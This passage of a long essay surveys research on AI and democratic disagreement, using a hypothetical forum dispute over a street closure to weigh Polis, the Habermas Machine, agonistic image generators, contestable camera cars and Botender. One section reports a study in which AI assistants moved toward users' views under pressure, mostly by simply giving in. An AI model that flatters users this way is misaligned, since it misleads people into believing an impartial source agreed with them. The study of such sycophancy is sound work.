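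A view can also disappear when researchers turn votes into training data. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a two-year project in which 30 community organizations helped train an image generator to draw more inclusive public spaces. Participants came up with 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as accessibility and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of images, and a majority vote decided which image in each pair the model should learn to prefer. Evaluators chose the trained model's pictures more often than the original's, but they often had no preference. Mushkani warns that a neutral answer may reflect a balanced trade-off or a disagreement that should not be forced into a yes or no.

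### How defenders reply

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue for using AI to help large numbers of people deliberate. They accept that language models underrepresent minorities but see this as a problem to fix, and they point out that the existing alternatives also leave people out. Town halls favor people with free time and confidence, and social media favors whoever provokes the most outrage. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who compares AI with a perfect meeting. A single parent who works nights might have more influence through an imperfect Polis vote than through a public hearing at six in the evening.

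They also distinguish between AI that finds agreement among things people have written and AI that generates a statement for them to agree on. They prefer the first, because the second may replace the participants' own thinking. By this standard, Polis is safer than the Habermas Machine. The distinction helps keep participants in control of the wording, but it offers minorities little protection. In the forum, the drivers wrote their own rule, and Polis correctly showed that almost nobody else agreed with it.

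*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* proposes changing how the machine adds up preferences. Since the count is a separate step, designers could give minorities more weight, and a predecessor of the Habermas Machine tested a method that considers only the least satisfied person. In the forum, a similar method would judge each proposed rule by the group that likes it least. The first rule would get 60 percent, from the drivers. The second would get 20 percent, also from the drivers, and the drivers' own rule would get 10 percent, from the residents. The order is the same as before. The method protects whichever group is least satisfied, and when the drivers propose a rule, that group is the residents.

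For larger groups, the same article suggests working in stages. A thousand people could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten, and the machine could look for common ground at each table and then among the tables. People could check the result by reading the statements from each stage to see where an argument had dropped out. But working in stages could also make the loss worse. If ten tables had one driver each, the pharmacy might get half a sentence in every table's statement and nothing in the final one. The article acknowledges that seeking approval from very large groups might produce short, bland statements.

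Minorities can also do well when nobody tries to find agreement. Wichers reports that in Japan's 2026 lower house election, a new party called Team Mirai used a chatbot to discuss its proposals with voters, answering more than 38,000 questions and collecting over 6,000 suggestions. While other parties promised to cut the consumption tax, Team Mirai chose to represent the significant minority of voters who doubted that this was wise, and it won 11 seats with almost 7 percent of the vote. It could do this because a party can win seats without the support of the other 93 percent, whereas the drivers share one assistant with everyone else in the forum. The chatbot was also limited, since its published code contained a list of blocked words.

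The defenders' most promising reply is that common ground can include an agreed description of a disagreement. A group might say that its members agree on one point and disagree on another, much as Dryzek and Niemeyer recommend. Tessler and colleagues also mention that members may endorse a statement as a fair account of everyone's views without agreeing with all of it.

The forum could vote on a fourth rule: "Report the drivers' objection, and say that most members don't share it." If 45 residents, 20 shopkeepers and 9 drivers accepted this, it would score 0.406 and beat the other three. But the formula only ranks rules that people submit, so somebody would first have to propose this one. The residents may not think of it, and the drivers may be reluctant to ask for a sentence saying that most of their neighbors disagree with them.

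## What happens when AI systems show disagreement or can be disputed

If the forum told its assistant to report the drivers' objection, every newcomer who asked about the street would learn that people disagree about it. The drivers would still need a way to complain if the assistant reported the objection badly. Researchers have built and tested systems for both purposes, but most tests were small, and few involved people who were actually in conflict.

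### Twenty readings of one request

In early 2024, Google faced a public backlash after Gemini, which it had tuned to show a range of people, generated pictures of Nazi soldiers as people of color. In *Unsettling the Hegemony of Intention*, Shaw, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that Google went wrong by imposing one standard of diversity on everyone. They also criticize the usual alternative, giving users exactly the picture they have in mind, because it leaves users' assumptions unexamined. Their own image generator, which draws on Mouffe and on Crawford's question about whether an algorithm can be agonistic, shows users competing interpretations of a request before it makes any images.

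A user might type "the signing of the Declaration of Independence". A language model picks out the main subject, the program searches Wikipedia for 50 related pages, and a second model uses the titles to choose 40 relevant ones. For each page, the program divides the number of edits by the number of people who made them. A page with 3,000 edits scores 10 if 300 people made them and 2 if 1,500 people did. The program keeps the 20 pages with the highest scores. Earlier research found that controversial pages tend to have many edits and comparatively few editors, presumably because the same people keep undoing each other's changes. The measure is quick to compute, but a page that a single enthusiast has polished for years would also score highly.

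Next, the second model guesses five mental images an "average person" might have of the subject, and for each page it writes a description that departs from them. The user sees the descriptions with sample pictures and sources. Clicking on one brings up a justification in the form "you may assume..., but...", and a button to accept it appears after three seconds. The user can edit the description before generating images.

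To test the generator, Shaw and colleagues asked 29 students at one American university to make collages of ten images on subjects such as "a gun owner" or "Jesus". Each student began with a plain generator and then tried to improve the collage with three others, in varying order. One rewrote requests to specify ethnicity and gender, using instructions that had reportedly leaked from OpenAI's image generator. Another suggested more detailed and attractive versions of the request, and the third was the agonistic one. The researchers classified each image added by whether the student had already intended it.

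| Generator | How much it made students rethink their mental picture (1 to 5) | Added images the student already intended | Added images that expanded the student's intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.03 | 98% | 2% |
| Diversity rewriting | 1.48 | 95% | 5% |
| Suggested details | 1.93 | 90% | 6% |
| Agonistic | 2.97 | 67% | 19% |

The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures for expanded intentions, but in the same order: 21 percent for the agonistic generator, 8 percent for suggested details, 7 percent for diversity rewriting and 3 percent for the plain generator. These percentages are based on few images. Students added about three images each with the agonistic generator, or roughly 90 in all, so 19 percent is about 17 images. The two researchers who led the work also conducted the interviews and did the classifying.

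Surprisingly, students mentioned diversity as a reason for adding an image slightly less often with the diversity generator than with the plain one, and they felt less in control. Several rejected its pictures as historically false. With the agonistic generator, students could see where an unfamiliar picture came from and refuse it. One student had imagined the signing of the Declaration of Independence as white men around a table. After seeing an interpretation that drew on the Haitian declaration, the student realized that many nations have one and said, "I was so narrow-minded in my approach." Other students thought some interpretations were irrelevant or inappropriate, and one said the generator would sometimes "hit a home run" and sometimes go "wildly off track".

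### Reflection and contest

Changing one person's mind is different from a contest between groups. Mouffe's adversaries defend their own ideas and can answer back, but the only people present in the experiment were a student and an interviewer. One student making a collage of "an Arab person" saw a picture of a Sudanese Arab and said the collage lacked this identity. The student then left it out because it "does not resonate with me". That is a reasonable way to make a collage, and no Sudanese Arab was there to object. The students also had no shared result to dispute, since each made a separate collage.

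Shaw and colleagues measured reflection because they regard it as a core principle underlying agonistic contest, and reflection may well help people prepare for such a contest. A resident who has already thought about the walk from the nearest parking space will probably listen to the drivers differently. But the resident can also close the window without the drivers ever knowing.

*Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) makes a broader case for AI that challenges its users, drawing partly on DiSalvo's adversarial design. It points out that people already enjoy this in video games, where computer opponents strengthen players' skills. The comparison is good, but it also shows how limited this sort of opposition is, because a player who loses to a computer doesn't have to share anything with it afterward.

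Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, want people to be able to contest decisions about AI collectively, to protect against mistaken, exclusionary or arbitrary ones. By that standard, the image generator gives people no way to contest decisions, although its method could support a process that does. The program could draw only on disputes that Wikipedia's editors had already had, and Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that Wikipedia has political and cultural biases. Wikipedia is also unlikely to have a page about the forum's street, so a local version of the program would have to look for disputes in the forum's own discussions.

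### Synthetic opponents for designers

Designers who can't get all the interested parties into a room could ask an AI agent to play them. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to improve a city website where residents report problems such as potholes and graffiti. After a first draft, the students split into three groups of 15. One group reviewed its work without help. Another read written steps for thinking about conflicts between stakeholders. The third worked with an agent that read each student's notes and listened to the student think aloud. The agent then posted two rounds of four objections, each on behalf of a stakeholder and in a deliberately combative tone.

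The objections were often specific enough to act on. One student wanted software to merge duplicate reports, and the agent objected that residents might feel their efforts were devalued. The student changed the design so that the second person's name would appear on the existing report. Another planned to give active users' requests more priority. The agent objected that the site could become a popularity contest, and the student deleted two features.

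Students who worked with the agent edited an average of 1.93 of their ideas, compared with 1.60 for those who read the written steps and 0.53 for those without help. The difference between the agent and the written steps was not statistically significant. Both groups also gave the same average rating, 5.47 out of 7, for how much they had reconsidered what makes a design effective, compared with 4.00 for students without help. Most of this benefit may therefore come from thinking about conflict in an orderly way, which written steps can also support. The agent may have been less discouraging than the written steps. Students with the written steps added an average of 0.80 new ideas, significantly fewer than the 2.13 from students without help, while students with the agent added 1.27. One student who read the steps said that imagining the stakeholders' questions "brought all those ideas down".

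None of the groups reported much change in the direction of their designs or how they framed the goal. Agonists hope that conflict will lead people to question the terms of a decision, but here it mostly improved the details. The session lasted 90 minutes and the participants were novices, so a longer project might have turned out differently.

The agent also allowed students to declare parts of a design settled. Eleven of the 15 used this to protect ideas from further objections, including three who protected their decision to use a chatbot or AI. Real opponents don't offer this option. If the forum's moderators could mark "space by head count" as settled before consulting an imitation driver, they would not hear the drivers' main complaint.

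Han and Martelaro warn that an agent can't show how common or important a concern is, or whether it comes from anyone's experience. Some students felt more confident because they had "tested" their ideas against it. That confidence would be misplaced if it led a design team to stop meeting residents. An agent might well bring up the pharmacy, but it wouldn't reveal that several of the drivers can reach it only by parking outside, or whether they would accept a space around the corner.

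### An assistant that agrees with everyone

Most people who ask an AI about a dispute are using an assistant, not an agent that argues with them. Developers have trained that assistant partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that this hides disagreement. The forum's assistant might agree with a resident who says the closure is good for everyone, and also with a driver who says it is discrimination. Anyone who read both conversations would think the assistant represented a variety of views, but the resident and the driver would each come to the next meeting believing an impartial source had agreed with them.

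The Pluralistic Repair Score combines three behaviours proposed for AI assistants. Scoping means making clear that a view on a contested question is partial. Signalling means naming other reasonable views or evidence that conflict with what the user says. Repair means changing position only for a reason, such as new evidence or an overlooked value, and not because the user is annoyed.

The score applies to an answer given after pressure from the user. Scoping and signalling each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Repair counts as 1 if the assistant changed its position for a good reason or held firm and explained why, 0.5 if reasons and pressure were mixed, and 0 if it gave in. The score is the product of the three numbers, so any zero makes it zero. Suppose the assistant mentions the pharmacy, and a resident replies, "You're being negative. Just say it's a good plan." If the assistant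 then says it's a good plan, it scores 0. It scores 1 if it says the answer depends on how one weighs quiet evenings against access, repeats the drivers' objection and keeps its position.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 198 two-step conversations of this kind, and GPT-4o on 100 of them. Claude moved toward the user's view after pressure in 73 percent of the conversations and GPT-4o in 81 percent. When Claude revised its position, annotators judged that it had good reasons in 18 percent of cases and simply gave in in 49 percent. For GPT-4o, the figures were 11 and 62 percent. Claude's average score was 0.21 and GPT-4o's was 0.14. Both models did best when the user's claim could be checked against facts, and worst on personal and professional questions.

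These figures need some caution. The researchers wrote the conversations themselves, and both companies have since released newer models. In a third of the conversations the user's original claim was broadly correct, so moving toward the user wasn't always a mistake. Annotators who were unsure about a revision had to record that the model had given in. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe their figures for giving in as lower bounds, but this rule would tend to make them too high. Claude's average score of 0.21 also doesn't fit the definition of the score. Only 11.6 percent of Claude's answers after pressure contained any scoping, and an answer without it scores zero, so the average can't exceed 0.116. Either the researchers calculated the average in some other way or one of the numbers is wrong. The finding that both models usually moved toward the user doesn't depend on this score.

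The scoring rules also have to define what counts as a good reason. A driver who says for the third time, "But I still can't get to the pharmacy," is insisting without new evidence. If the assistant then gave the objection more prominence, the annotators would probably conclude that it had given in. But the objection may have been strong enough the first time, and the assistant could have been wrong to pass over it. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that researchers will tend to treat their own standards of evidence as neutral, and they suggest reporting separate scores under different standards, including some that accept lived experience as a reason.

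### Disagreement that isn't there

Systems that look for disagreement can also exaggerate it. The image generator always picks the 20 highest-scoring pages out of 40, even if hardly anyone disagrees about the subject. The design agent always produced eight objections, and only about half of the 125 labels students attached to them were "useful".

False balance is most harmful when one side is wrong about a fact. If someone in the forum wrongly claimed that the pharmacy had closed last year, the assistant should check and correct the claim rather than report that members disagree. Vishwarupe and colleagues allow for this, since their idea of signalling includes pointing out evidence that conflicts with the user's claim. Claims that mix facts and values, such as "hardly anyone needs to park there", are harder to handle. An assistant could give the city's count of parking spaces, explain that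 the count leaves out people who have stopped coming, and leave open how much a small number of people should matter.

An assistant can also give the wrong impression of how many people hold a view. If it presented "sixty residents are in favor" and "one member thinks the street should become a canal" in sentences of equal length, a newcomer might think the forum was evenly split. Saying how many people support each view would prevent that, but it would again reduce the drivers to ten people out of a hundred, which is why they objected to allocating space by head count. The forum could reasonably decide that a serious harm to a few people deserves a full hearing and the canal proposal doesn't, as long as someone takes responsibility for that decision.

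### What makes a system contestable

So far, the people who see a disagreement have had no power over the system that shows it. A system is contestable if people can dispute its decisions or its design and someone is obliged to respond. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analyzed submissions about a proposed AI ethics framework for Australia and found that most treated contesting a decision as something people do afterward, as in an appeal, and few treated it as something to design into the system.

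Kars Alfrink, a Dutch design researcher, wants designers to plan for disputes from the beginning. A chapter of Alfrink's dissertation, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (2024), sets out a framework called Contestable AI by Design. Five of its elements are features of the system: built-in safeguards against harmful behavior, interactive control over automated decisions, explanations, a way to ask for human review, and tools that let affected people or outsiders scrutinize the system. The other six are practices for the organization that develops and runs it: safeguards before the system goes into use, agonistic approaches to development in which stakeholders can argue over the choices, quality assurance during development, quality assurance after release, plans for reducing risks, and oversight by third parties. If a camera system issues parking fines, the explanation could be a set of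 photographs and the human review an appeal. Tools for scrutiny might let a motorists' association see how often the cameras misread license plates.

Alfrink builds on work that separates explanations from justifications. An explanation describes how a system reached its result, while a justification gives reasons why the result is right by some standard outside the system. If the forum's moderators explained that the assistant allots space by head count, the drivers would understand but be no happier. They want to know why head count is the right standard, which a description of the software can't answer.

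In *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) tried to give practitioners the idea behind the framework as well as the list. They made an infographic of the Agonistic Arena, a metaphor from agonistic political theory in which a public AI system is a place where people fight over decisions. They used it in workshops where 18 practitioners redesigned existing public systems and produced ten concepts. The researchers also found two rival metaphors in this area, the Black Box and the Sovereign. Judging by the names, people who think of a system as a black box will probably want to look inside it, and people who think of it as a sovereign will probably want a better ruler, so neither group has much reason to build a place for opponents to meet.

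Seeing inside an AI system is often of little use by itself. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) argue that most explanations of AI are too technical for the public, cover only the model, and give people no way to change anything. They call transparency meaningful when it connects to people's lives and to something they can do. One of their examples is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where companies hire people for small online tasks. The site kept workers from sharing information about the companies. Researchers built a separate site, Turkopticon, where workers could tell each other how companies had treated them, and this helped them act together to get better jobs. This is much closer to a contest between groups than anything in the image generator.

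### Camera cars in Amsterdam

Amsterdam uses cars with cameras to check whether drivers have paid for parking. Software reads the license plates and looks them up in a national register. If there is no payment within five minutes, an inspector examines four photographs for special circumstances, such as someone unloading goods, and sends a colleague on a scooter if in doubt. Otherwise the owner receives a fine, which they can appeal within six weeks on a website that shows the photographs.

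*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) examines what would stop the city from going further than the explanation and human review it already offered. The researchers made a two-minute video about an imaginary camera car that looks for garbage. In the video, residents feel spied on, the software mistakes someone's belongings for trash, and garbage piles up where an outdated model doesn't predict it. The residents read an explanation, contact the city and argue their case with an official, and the two sides decide what to do. The city then improves the system. The researchers showed the video to 17 civil servants who worked with AI, then interviewed them about it.

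Alfrink and colleagues didn't interview anyone who had received a fine. They acknowledge that they heard only from civil servants, and ten of the 17 worked in innovation and research, mostly on pilot projects. The study can therefore show obstacles inside a city government, but not whether drivers find the appeals website fair or how many give up before using it.

The civil servants were frank about the obstacles. Formal procedures could be expensive and stressful, and still relied heavily on paper mail. One said the city is quick to treat a person who objects as a difficult citizen, and that after ten similar complaints it should consider whether something is wrong. Departments passed complaints to one another. The city also had no routine for updating old software after an election, so a new council could change its parking policy while the cameras kept enforcing the old one. Mouffe would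 see this as a political decision that has come to look like a technical fact.

Alfrink and colleagues used the interviews to build a model with five routes for contesting a public system. People can appeal a decision, take part in developing the software, or take part in making the policy behind it. Developers can also study all the appeals together to look for flaws, and policymakers can do the same. The city put most of its effort into individual appeals and participation in development.

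The routes that combine appeals matter most for a group like the drivers. If ten drivers complained separately about the assistant, the moderators could reply to each one and correct ten sentences. Only someone who read the complaints together would notice that they all came from disabled people and concerned the same rule. Some civil servants proposed making complaints about algorithms public, or at least showing them to the city council, so that politicians could notice such a pattern.

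### Who complains

Several of the civil servants worried about what they called reporting inequality. Wealthier neighborhoods report stray garbage more often, so they get more of it collected. Amsterdam's real experiment with garbage-detecting cars was partly an attempt to correct this, because a camera can detect garbage whether or not anyone reports it. If residents could then challenge where the trucks went, the people who already complained most might regain their advantage.

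Unequal rates of appeal are a serious problem for the idea of contestability. Suppose the parking cameras make 100 mistakes in each of two districts, and 40 people appeal in one but only 10 in the other. If the city judges by the number of appeals, it will think the first district has four times as many mistakes, and it will probably send its best people there. People may stay silent because they have no time, read Dutch poorly, distrust the city or don't know that software was involved. Pierri encountered a similar silence among people with mental health problems.

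The civil servants disagreed about the remedy. Some didn't want individual complaints to lead directly to changes in a system. Others accepted such changes if they benefited most citizens, which changes made for the forum's drivers would not do. The city sometimes pays people to take part in consultations or goes to local festivals to find them. An outside service objects to parking fines for people for free, which probably reaches some who would never write an appeal themselves. A city could also check a random sample of fines, including those that nobody has appealed. That would take the burden off the person who received the fine and show more accurately where the mistakes are.

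All of this costs money. One of the civil servants said that colleagues who handle freedom of information requests were two years behind, and expected similar delays in disputes about AI. Another said the video assumes "a very assertive citizen" and an official who is willing to listen, has the time and is committed to acting. A right to complain would be of little use to a driver with a prescription to collect if the answer took two years.

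### Voting on what a bot should say

People who share a small system may be able to settle some disputes before the system makes any decisions. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets members of a Discord server, an online community with its own chat channels, design a bot together. A member proposes a task by writing when the bot should act and what it should do. Other members can edit the proposal, discuss it and vote on it. By default, a proposal needs three upvotes before anyone can put it into use.

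Botender also produces test cases for disagreement. One language model looks for a phrase in the proposal that is ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unintended effects on the community. Another writes a message that would expose the problem, the bot answers it, and a third model checks whether the answer shows the problem. A final model picks five cases. Members then mark the bot's answers as good or bad, and must judge at least one before they can vote to deploy the proposal.

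This could help with the forum's difficulty over the word "balanced", because an answer to a specific question, such as "Is the closure a good idea?", would reveal the disagreement. Kuo and colleagues expect this to happen often. They write that people may agree on the wording of an instruction and then find that they expected different behavior from it, which is close to what Mouffe took from Wittgenstein.

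In an online test, 90 people rated Botender's cases as more likely than ordinary ones to provoke disagreement about the bot's answer, with an average of 3.9 against 3.2. Kuo and colleagues then gave the software to 31 people on six servers for five days. The participants saved 800 cases, nearly all of them generated by Botender, and deployed 69 tasks, including a bot that calms angry users in the voice of an old cowboy. Members made 59 percent of their edits to proposals in response to a specific case. In one group, members who saw how a "gaslighting" bot would answer became reluctant to approve it. All but one of the 31 participants wanted to keep using the software.

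The servers were an easy test because they included groups of friends, a research lab and a band's fan community, and some participants said they had little to disagree about because they all thought alike. Each participant received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, so the study doesn't show how much work people would do unpaid. In the forum, relying on unpaid work would again favor members with free evenings. Six of the largest server's 429 members took part, and three upvotes there would represent less than 1 percent of the community. Kuo and colleagues say that software can hardly overcome a community's power dynamics, and they leave open how the process would work in larger groups.

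Botender's threshold of three upvotes lets a small group pass a rule but may leave it unable to block one, the opposite of how the consensus score in Polis works. The ten drivers could deploy "Always mention that the plan cuts off disabled drivers", and three residents could deploy "Present the plan as the forum's position" the same evening. Botender doesn't warn members when two rules conflict, although some participants asked for this. When a message arrives, a language model selects the most relevant rule and the bot follows it. If a newcomer asked about the street, the model's selection would settle the forum's dispute without the drivers or the residents having agreed to settle it that way.

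## Which decisions about a shared AI system call for agreement

Botender's bot has to give the newcomer some answer, so its model picks a rule. Wichers accepts some uses of AI in democratic politics but objects to systems that replace political argument instead of contributing to it. An AI system "must optimize for something", such as agreement or users' satisfaction, and whatever its designers choose will favor some values over others, whether or not they intend it.

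One of Wichers's examples comes from the election in which Team Mirai won its seats. Sho Miyazaki and Andrew Hall found that five major chatbots consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party to simulated voters with left-leaning views, although more moderate parties held similar positions on the issues tested. The chatbots could access the party's website and newspaper, whereas most major Japanese news outlets had blocked AI companies' web crawlers. The AI companies presumably did not intend to favor the Communists.

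The objection also relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that some values, such as liberty and equality, will always conflict. Democracies can't remove these conflicts, so they give the losing side opposition rights, courts, and a chance to reverse the decision later. Wichers argues that people who lose out from an algorithm's choice have no such standing. Publishing the code doesn't give them any, since they may be able to read the choice but not change it. Wichers therefore thinks that a better objective or better training couldn't solve the problem.

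*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for designers, who must choose a tool's aim before anyone uses it. Some tools are designed to moderate people's positions on a scale, the Habermas Machine is designed to find a statement that a group will endorse, and others are designed to improve each person's moral reasoning. Each aim is defensible in some contexts, but none addresses the main difficulties of radical moral disagreement.

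### Settings that are fixed for now

Wichers is right that no setting is neutral. Even an assistant that refused to discuss the closure would probably help whichever side newcomers had already heard from. But decisions people make without AI aren't neutral either, since a street is either open to cars or closed to them. The more serious charge is that the losers can't reopen the choice. Whether they can depends on who controls the system. A moderator can rewrite the forum's system instruction in a minute, and the drivers would have standing to reopen the choice if the forum's rules entitled them to a reply and a new vote.

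In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani calls this kind of settlement provisional consensus. People may still dislike the outcome, but the decision is legitimate because they can contest the procedure, the decision-makers give public reasons and record dissent, and the result can be revised. Mushkani also separates voice from standing. A consultation gives people voice. They have standing if they can, for example, stop a release under agreed conditions or appeal to a named person who must respond.

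This is a good reply to Wichers where the people affected control the setting, but a weaker one where the model's developer does. Team Mirai built its chatbot on Claude, and Anthropic had already determined much of Claude's behavior. The forum would be in the same position, since its members can reopen their own instruction but not a company's training decisions.

A provisional setting can also influence the vote on whether to keep it. If the assistant opens with the majority's view for six months, many voters at the review will have learned about the street from those summaries. The forum could reduce this influence by letting each side write its own account for the review, but it can't do much about effects that outlast the setting, such as a closure the city approved in the meantime.

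Wichers and Mushkani are closer than the objection suggests. Wichers ends by asking for value choices that are visible and contestable, much as Mushkani proposes, and accepts AI that maps a disagreement without choosing a side, as long as people make the decision.

### Alignment as managing conflict

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, also treat lasting disagreement as normal and try to design AI for it. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but the views are their own. They object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree on one ethics. They think societies hold together because courts, customs and negotiation keep conflicts from escalating, and they want AI developers to ask how people can live together rather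 than look for a single set of human values.

The appropriateness framework has four principles. Contextual grounding means telling a system where it is being used and by whom, because without this information designers choose defaults bland enough for the strictest setting. Community customization lets each community shape the norms of the systems it uses, within limits set by the wider society. Continual adaptation means the system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after release. Polycentric governance divides decisions among users, app developers, platforms and regulators, each with a defined role.

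The forum could use all four. Its members would write their own instruction, the assistant would know that "the closure" means this street, and complaints would lead to changes. But the framework handles differences between communities much better than differences within one. The residents and the drivers belong to the same forum, and the drivers are worried about letting the community decide.

The framework's emphasis on stability is a further problem for them. Leibo and colleagues observe that people may go along with an arrangement because they think it legitimate, or because of coercion or habit, and that a society can function either way. That is a fair description, but ten drivers who quietly stop going to the pharmacy don't threaten stability, so a designer who mainly wanted to prevent dangerous conflict could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong. Leibo and colleagues cite Mouffe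 with approval, but she would ask who had to lose for the peace to hold.

Customization also needs limits. In the version Leibo and colleagues sketch, the company that supplies the basic model keeps "fundamental safety guardrails", and others adapt the rest. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes a fixed floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, with room above it for different languages, conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values. The floor would stop the forum from instructing its assistant to deny that the drivers object, but it wouldn't do much to settle the forum's dispute over the order of two true sentences.

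### Harmony as a third option

*Value Alignment* (2024) finds that discussion of which values to build into AI has largely focused on consensus. It proposes an agonistic alternative based on Mouffe, then turns to the Confucian idea of harmony. This idea differs from the harmony view that Ehn and others rejected, in which conflicts are misunderstandings. Wong (2025), in *The Moral Beauty of Harmony in Music, Soup, Society, and State*, explains that early Confucian thinkers compared harmony to music and to cooking, since a soup needs ingredients that taste different, and that their ideal leaves room for disagreement and contest. Wong adds accommodation as a value that helps people live with their differences.

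In *Navigating AI Value Conflicts*, Xie also takes "harmony in diversity" as a guide and doubts that a universal standard for AI is tenable. In the forum, a consensus-seeker would look for a wording that everyone accepts, and an agonist would keep the rival wordings in view. Someone guided by harmony would ask what each group could adjust so that the others can live alongside it. The residents might then support a parking bay before anyone had won the argument. This approach is attractive and directs attention to the drivers' actual problem, but someone still has to decide who adjusts and by how much. In an unequal group, people will often expect the weaker side to accommodate the others.

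### When to add judgments up

Some disagreements are worth keeping because they make the system better. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect disagreement to help most in tasks that are complex or uncertain, or that need knowledge from a particular kind of experience, and to help little in routine tasks. For example, experts disagree in informative ways when they label medical data or test an AI system for dangerous weaknesses.

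Much of the benefit comes from people responding to one another. People who expect to be challenged bring more evidence and look harder for flaws in the other side's case. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore criticize methods such as Polis, which collect separate judgments and then search for agreement across groups. Full discussion takes a lot of resources, so they suggest showing people opposing views only where this is most useful, and asking them to give reasons for each judgment.

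Mushkani's dissertation, *The urban right to AI* (2026), offers rules for when a city may combine people's judgments into one measure. It proposes a public "value register" for AI systems that rate streets or draw designs. The register would separate qualities on which people's judgments have converged enough to serve as benchmarks from those they still dispute. Officials would have to hold a deliberation before using a score for a disputed quality to justify action. A "disagreement log" would record who differed, why, and what followed from it.

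The image generator that Mushkani's community organizations helped train shows why the distinction matters. Evaluators gave a neutral answer in 1,100 of 2,100 comparisons. Mushkani found that poor or nearly identical pictures led to more neutral answers, but evaluators were often neutral about inclusivity and diversity even when the pictures were clear and different. They may have been torn or unable to see inclusivity in a picture, and in either case a city shouldn't treat the score as an answer.

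Mushkani scales the safeguards to what is at stake. Low-impact internal analysis needs only documentation and periodic review, whereas a system that materially influences public spending would need independent audits and a way for residents to challenge it. Standing panels of 12 to 18 people could recommend pausing a system. No city has yet taken a system through the whole procedure, from purchase to retirement, and Mushkani warns that officials could complete every form without giving up any power. Agreement in people's ratings can also mislead, because those who would have disagreed may not have been invited.

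### Five features of a decision

None of these proposals specifies when a group should hold out for agreement, which here means an outcome that every group accepts, whatever its reasons. Five features of a decision give a rough guide. They follow from the proposals and from the cases in Malmö, California and Amsterdam, but nobody has tested the list on a working system.

The first question is whether one setting must bind everyone, because people who can have different settings without affecting each other don't need to agree. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, think that some decisions "require convergence", such as a model's constitution or a shared safety policy. But a group can converge on one text by voting, without everyone's consent.

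A right to reopen a decision is worth little after lasting damage, so the risk of irreversible harm is a reason to get everyone's acceptance beforehand. Waiting for that acceptance can also do lasting damage, and the comparison has to include what happens during the delay.

Leibo and colleagues doubt that anyone can sharply separate facts from values, because communities also differ over what counts as good evidence. They still distinguish disputes that better information might settle from those that come from incompatible values, and this is enough for practical purposes. A group should investigate disputes that information might settle rather than require agreement on them, because requiring agreement would let anyone veto an inconvenient fact.

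Inequality between the parties can be a reason for or against requiring agreement. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the most consequential failures are likely to occur where the people a system affects are not its owners. Requiring agreement helps the affected people only if they can tolerate the existing arrangement until agreement is reached, as with the drivers' veto over the summary.

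When it is unclear whether a decision needs agreement, the answer often depends on who can reopen it. If the people who lose a vote can force a new decision, a vote may well be enough. If only a company can change the setting, the people it affects may get only one chance to influence it, so they have more reason to insist on their terms before it takes effect.

The case for requiring agreement is strongest when one setting binds everyone, a mistake would do lasting harm that nobody could repair, and the weaker side is safe until agreement is reached. When people disagree about values but can undo the result, it is usually enough for them to agree on a procedure and leave the dispute itself open.

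### A separate setting for each person

The forum could avoid some of its arguments, without anyone losing a vote, by letting each member configure the assistant. Residents might choose summaries that begin with the quieter evenings, and drivers might choose ones that begin with the pharmacy. But the street would still be either open or closed, and each side would hear less of the other's case. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that pluralism concerns what happens within a conversation, and that a system doesn't achieve it just by giving varied answers overall. By that standard, a forum that gives every member a different and agreeable summary isn't pluralist, because there is no discussion.

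Personal settings are enough when they affect only the person who chose them, as when one member wants short answers in Arabic and another wants long ones in large type. Personal settings aren't enough when a setting exposes information about someone else, when members share the result, or when the setting influences how people vote on a common question. The forum also needs a default for people who haven't chosen anything, including the newcomers both sides most want to reach.

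Personalization also raises a privacy problem, because an assistant needs information about a person to adapt to them. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this problem with contextual grounding and want privacy protections to accompany it. If the assistant inferred from a member's questions that the member was disabled, it might give more useful answers, but it would also hold information the member had never chosen to share.

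### The forum's three settings

The forum has to set a privacy rule, a default description of the street plan and a threshold for removing comments. The five features suggest treating each decision differently.

| Feature | Privacy rule | Default description | Moderation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must one setting bind everyone? | Mostly, since one answer can expose another member | Yes, for newcomers | Yes, in a shared thread |
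| Can people reverse the harm? | No | Only until the city decides | Partly |
| Is the dispute about facts or values? | Both | Mostly values | Both |
| How unequal are the parties? | Drivers have more to lose | Drivers are heavily outnumbered | It depends on whose comments the program misjudges |
| Who can reopen it? | Members, but too late for anyone already exposed | Members, at a set review | Members, by appeal or a new vote |
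| **Treatment** | Agreement before anyone loosens the rule | Open dispute under an agreed procedure | Testing, then a vote that expires |

### The privacy rule

Suppose several drivers have told the assistant which medicines they collect and when, and a newcomer asks who opposes the closure. Under a cautious rule, the assistant would not share what members have told it about their health or movements without their permission.

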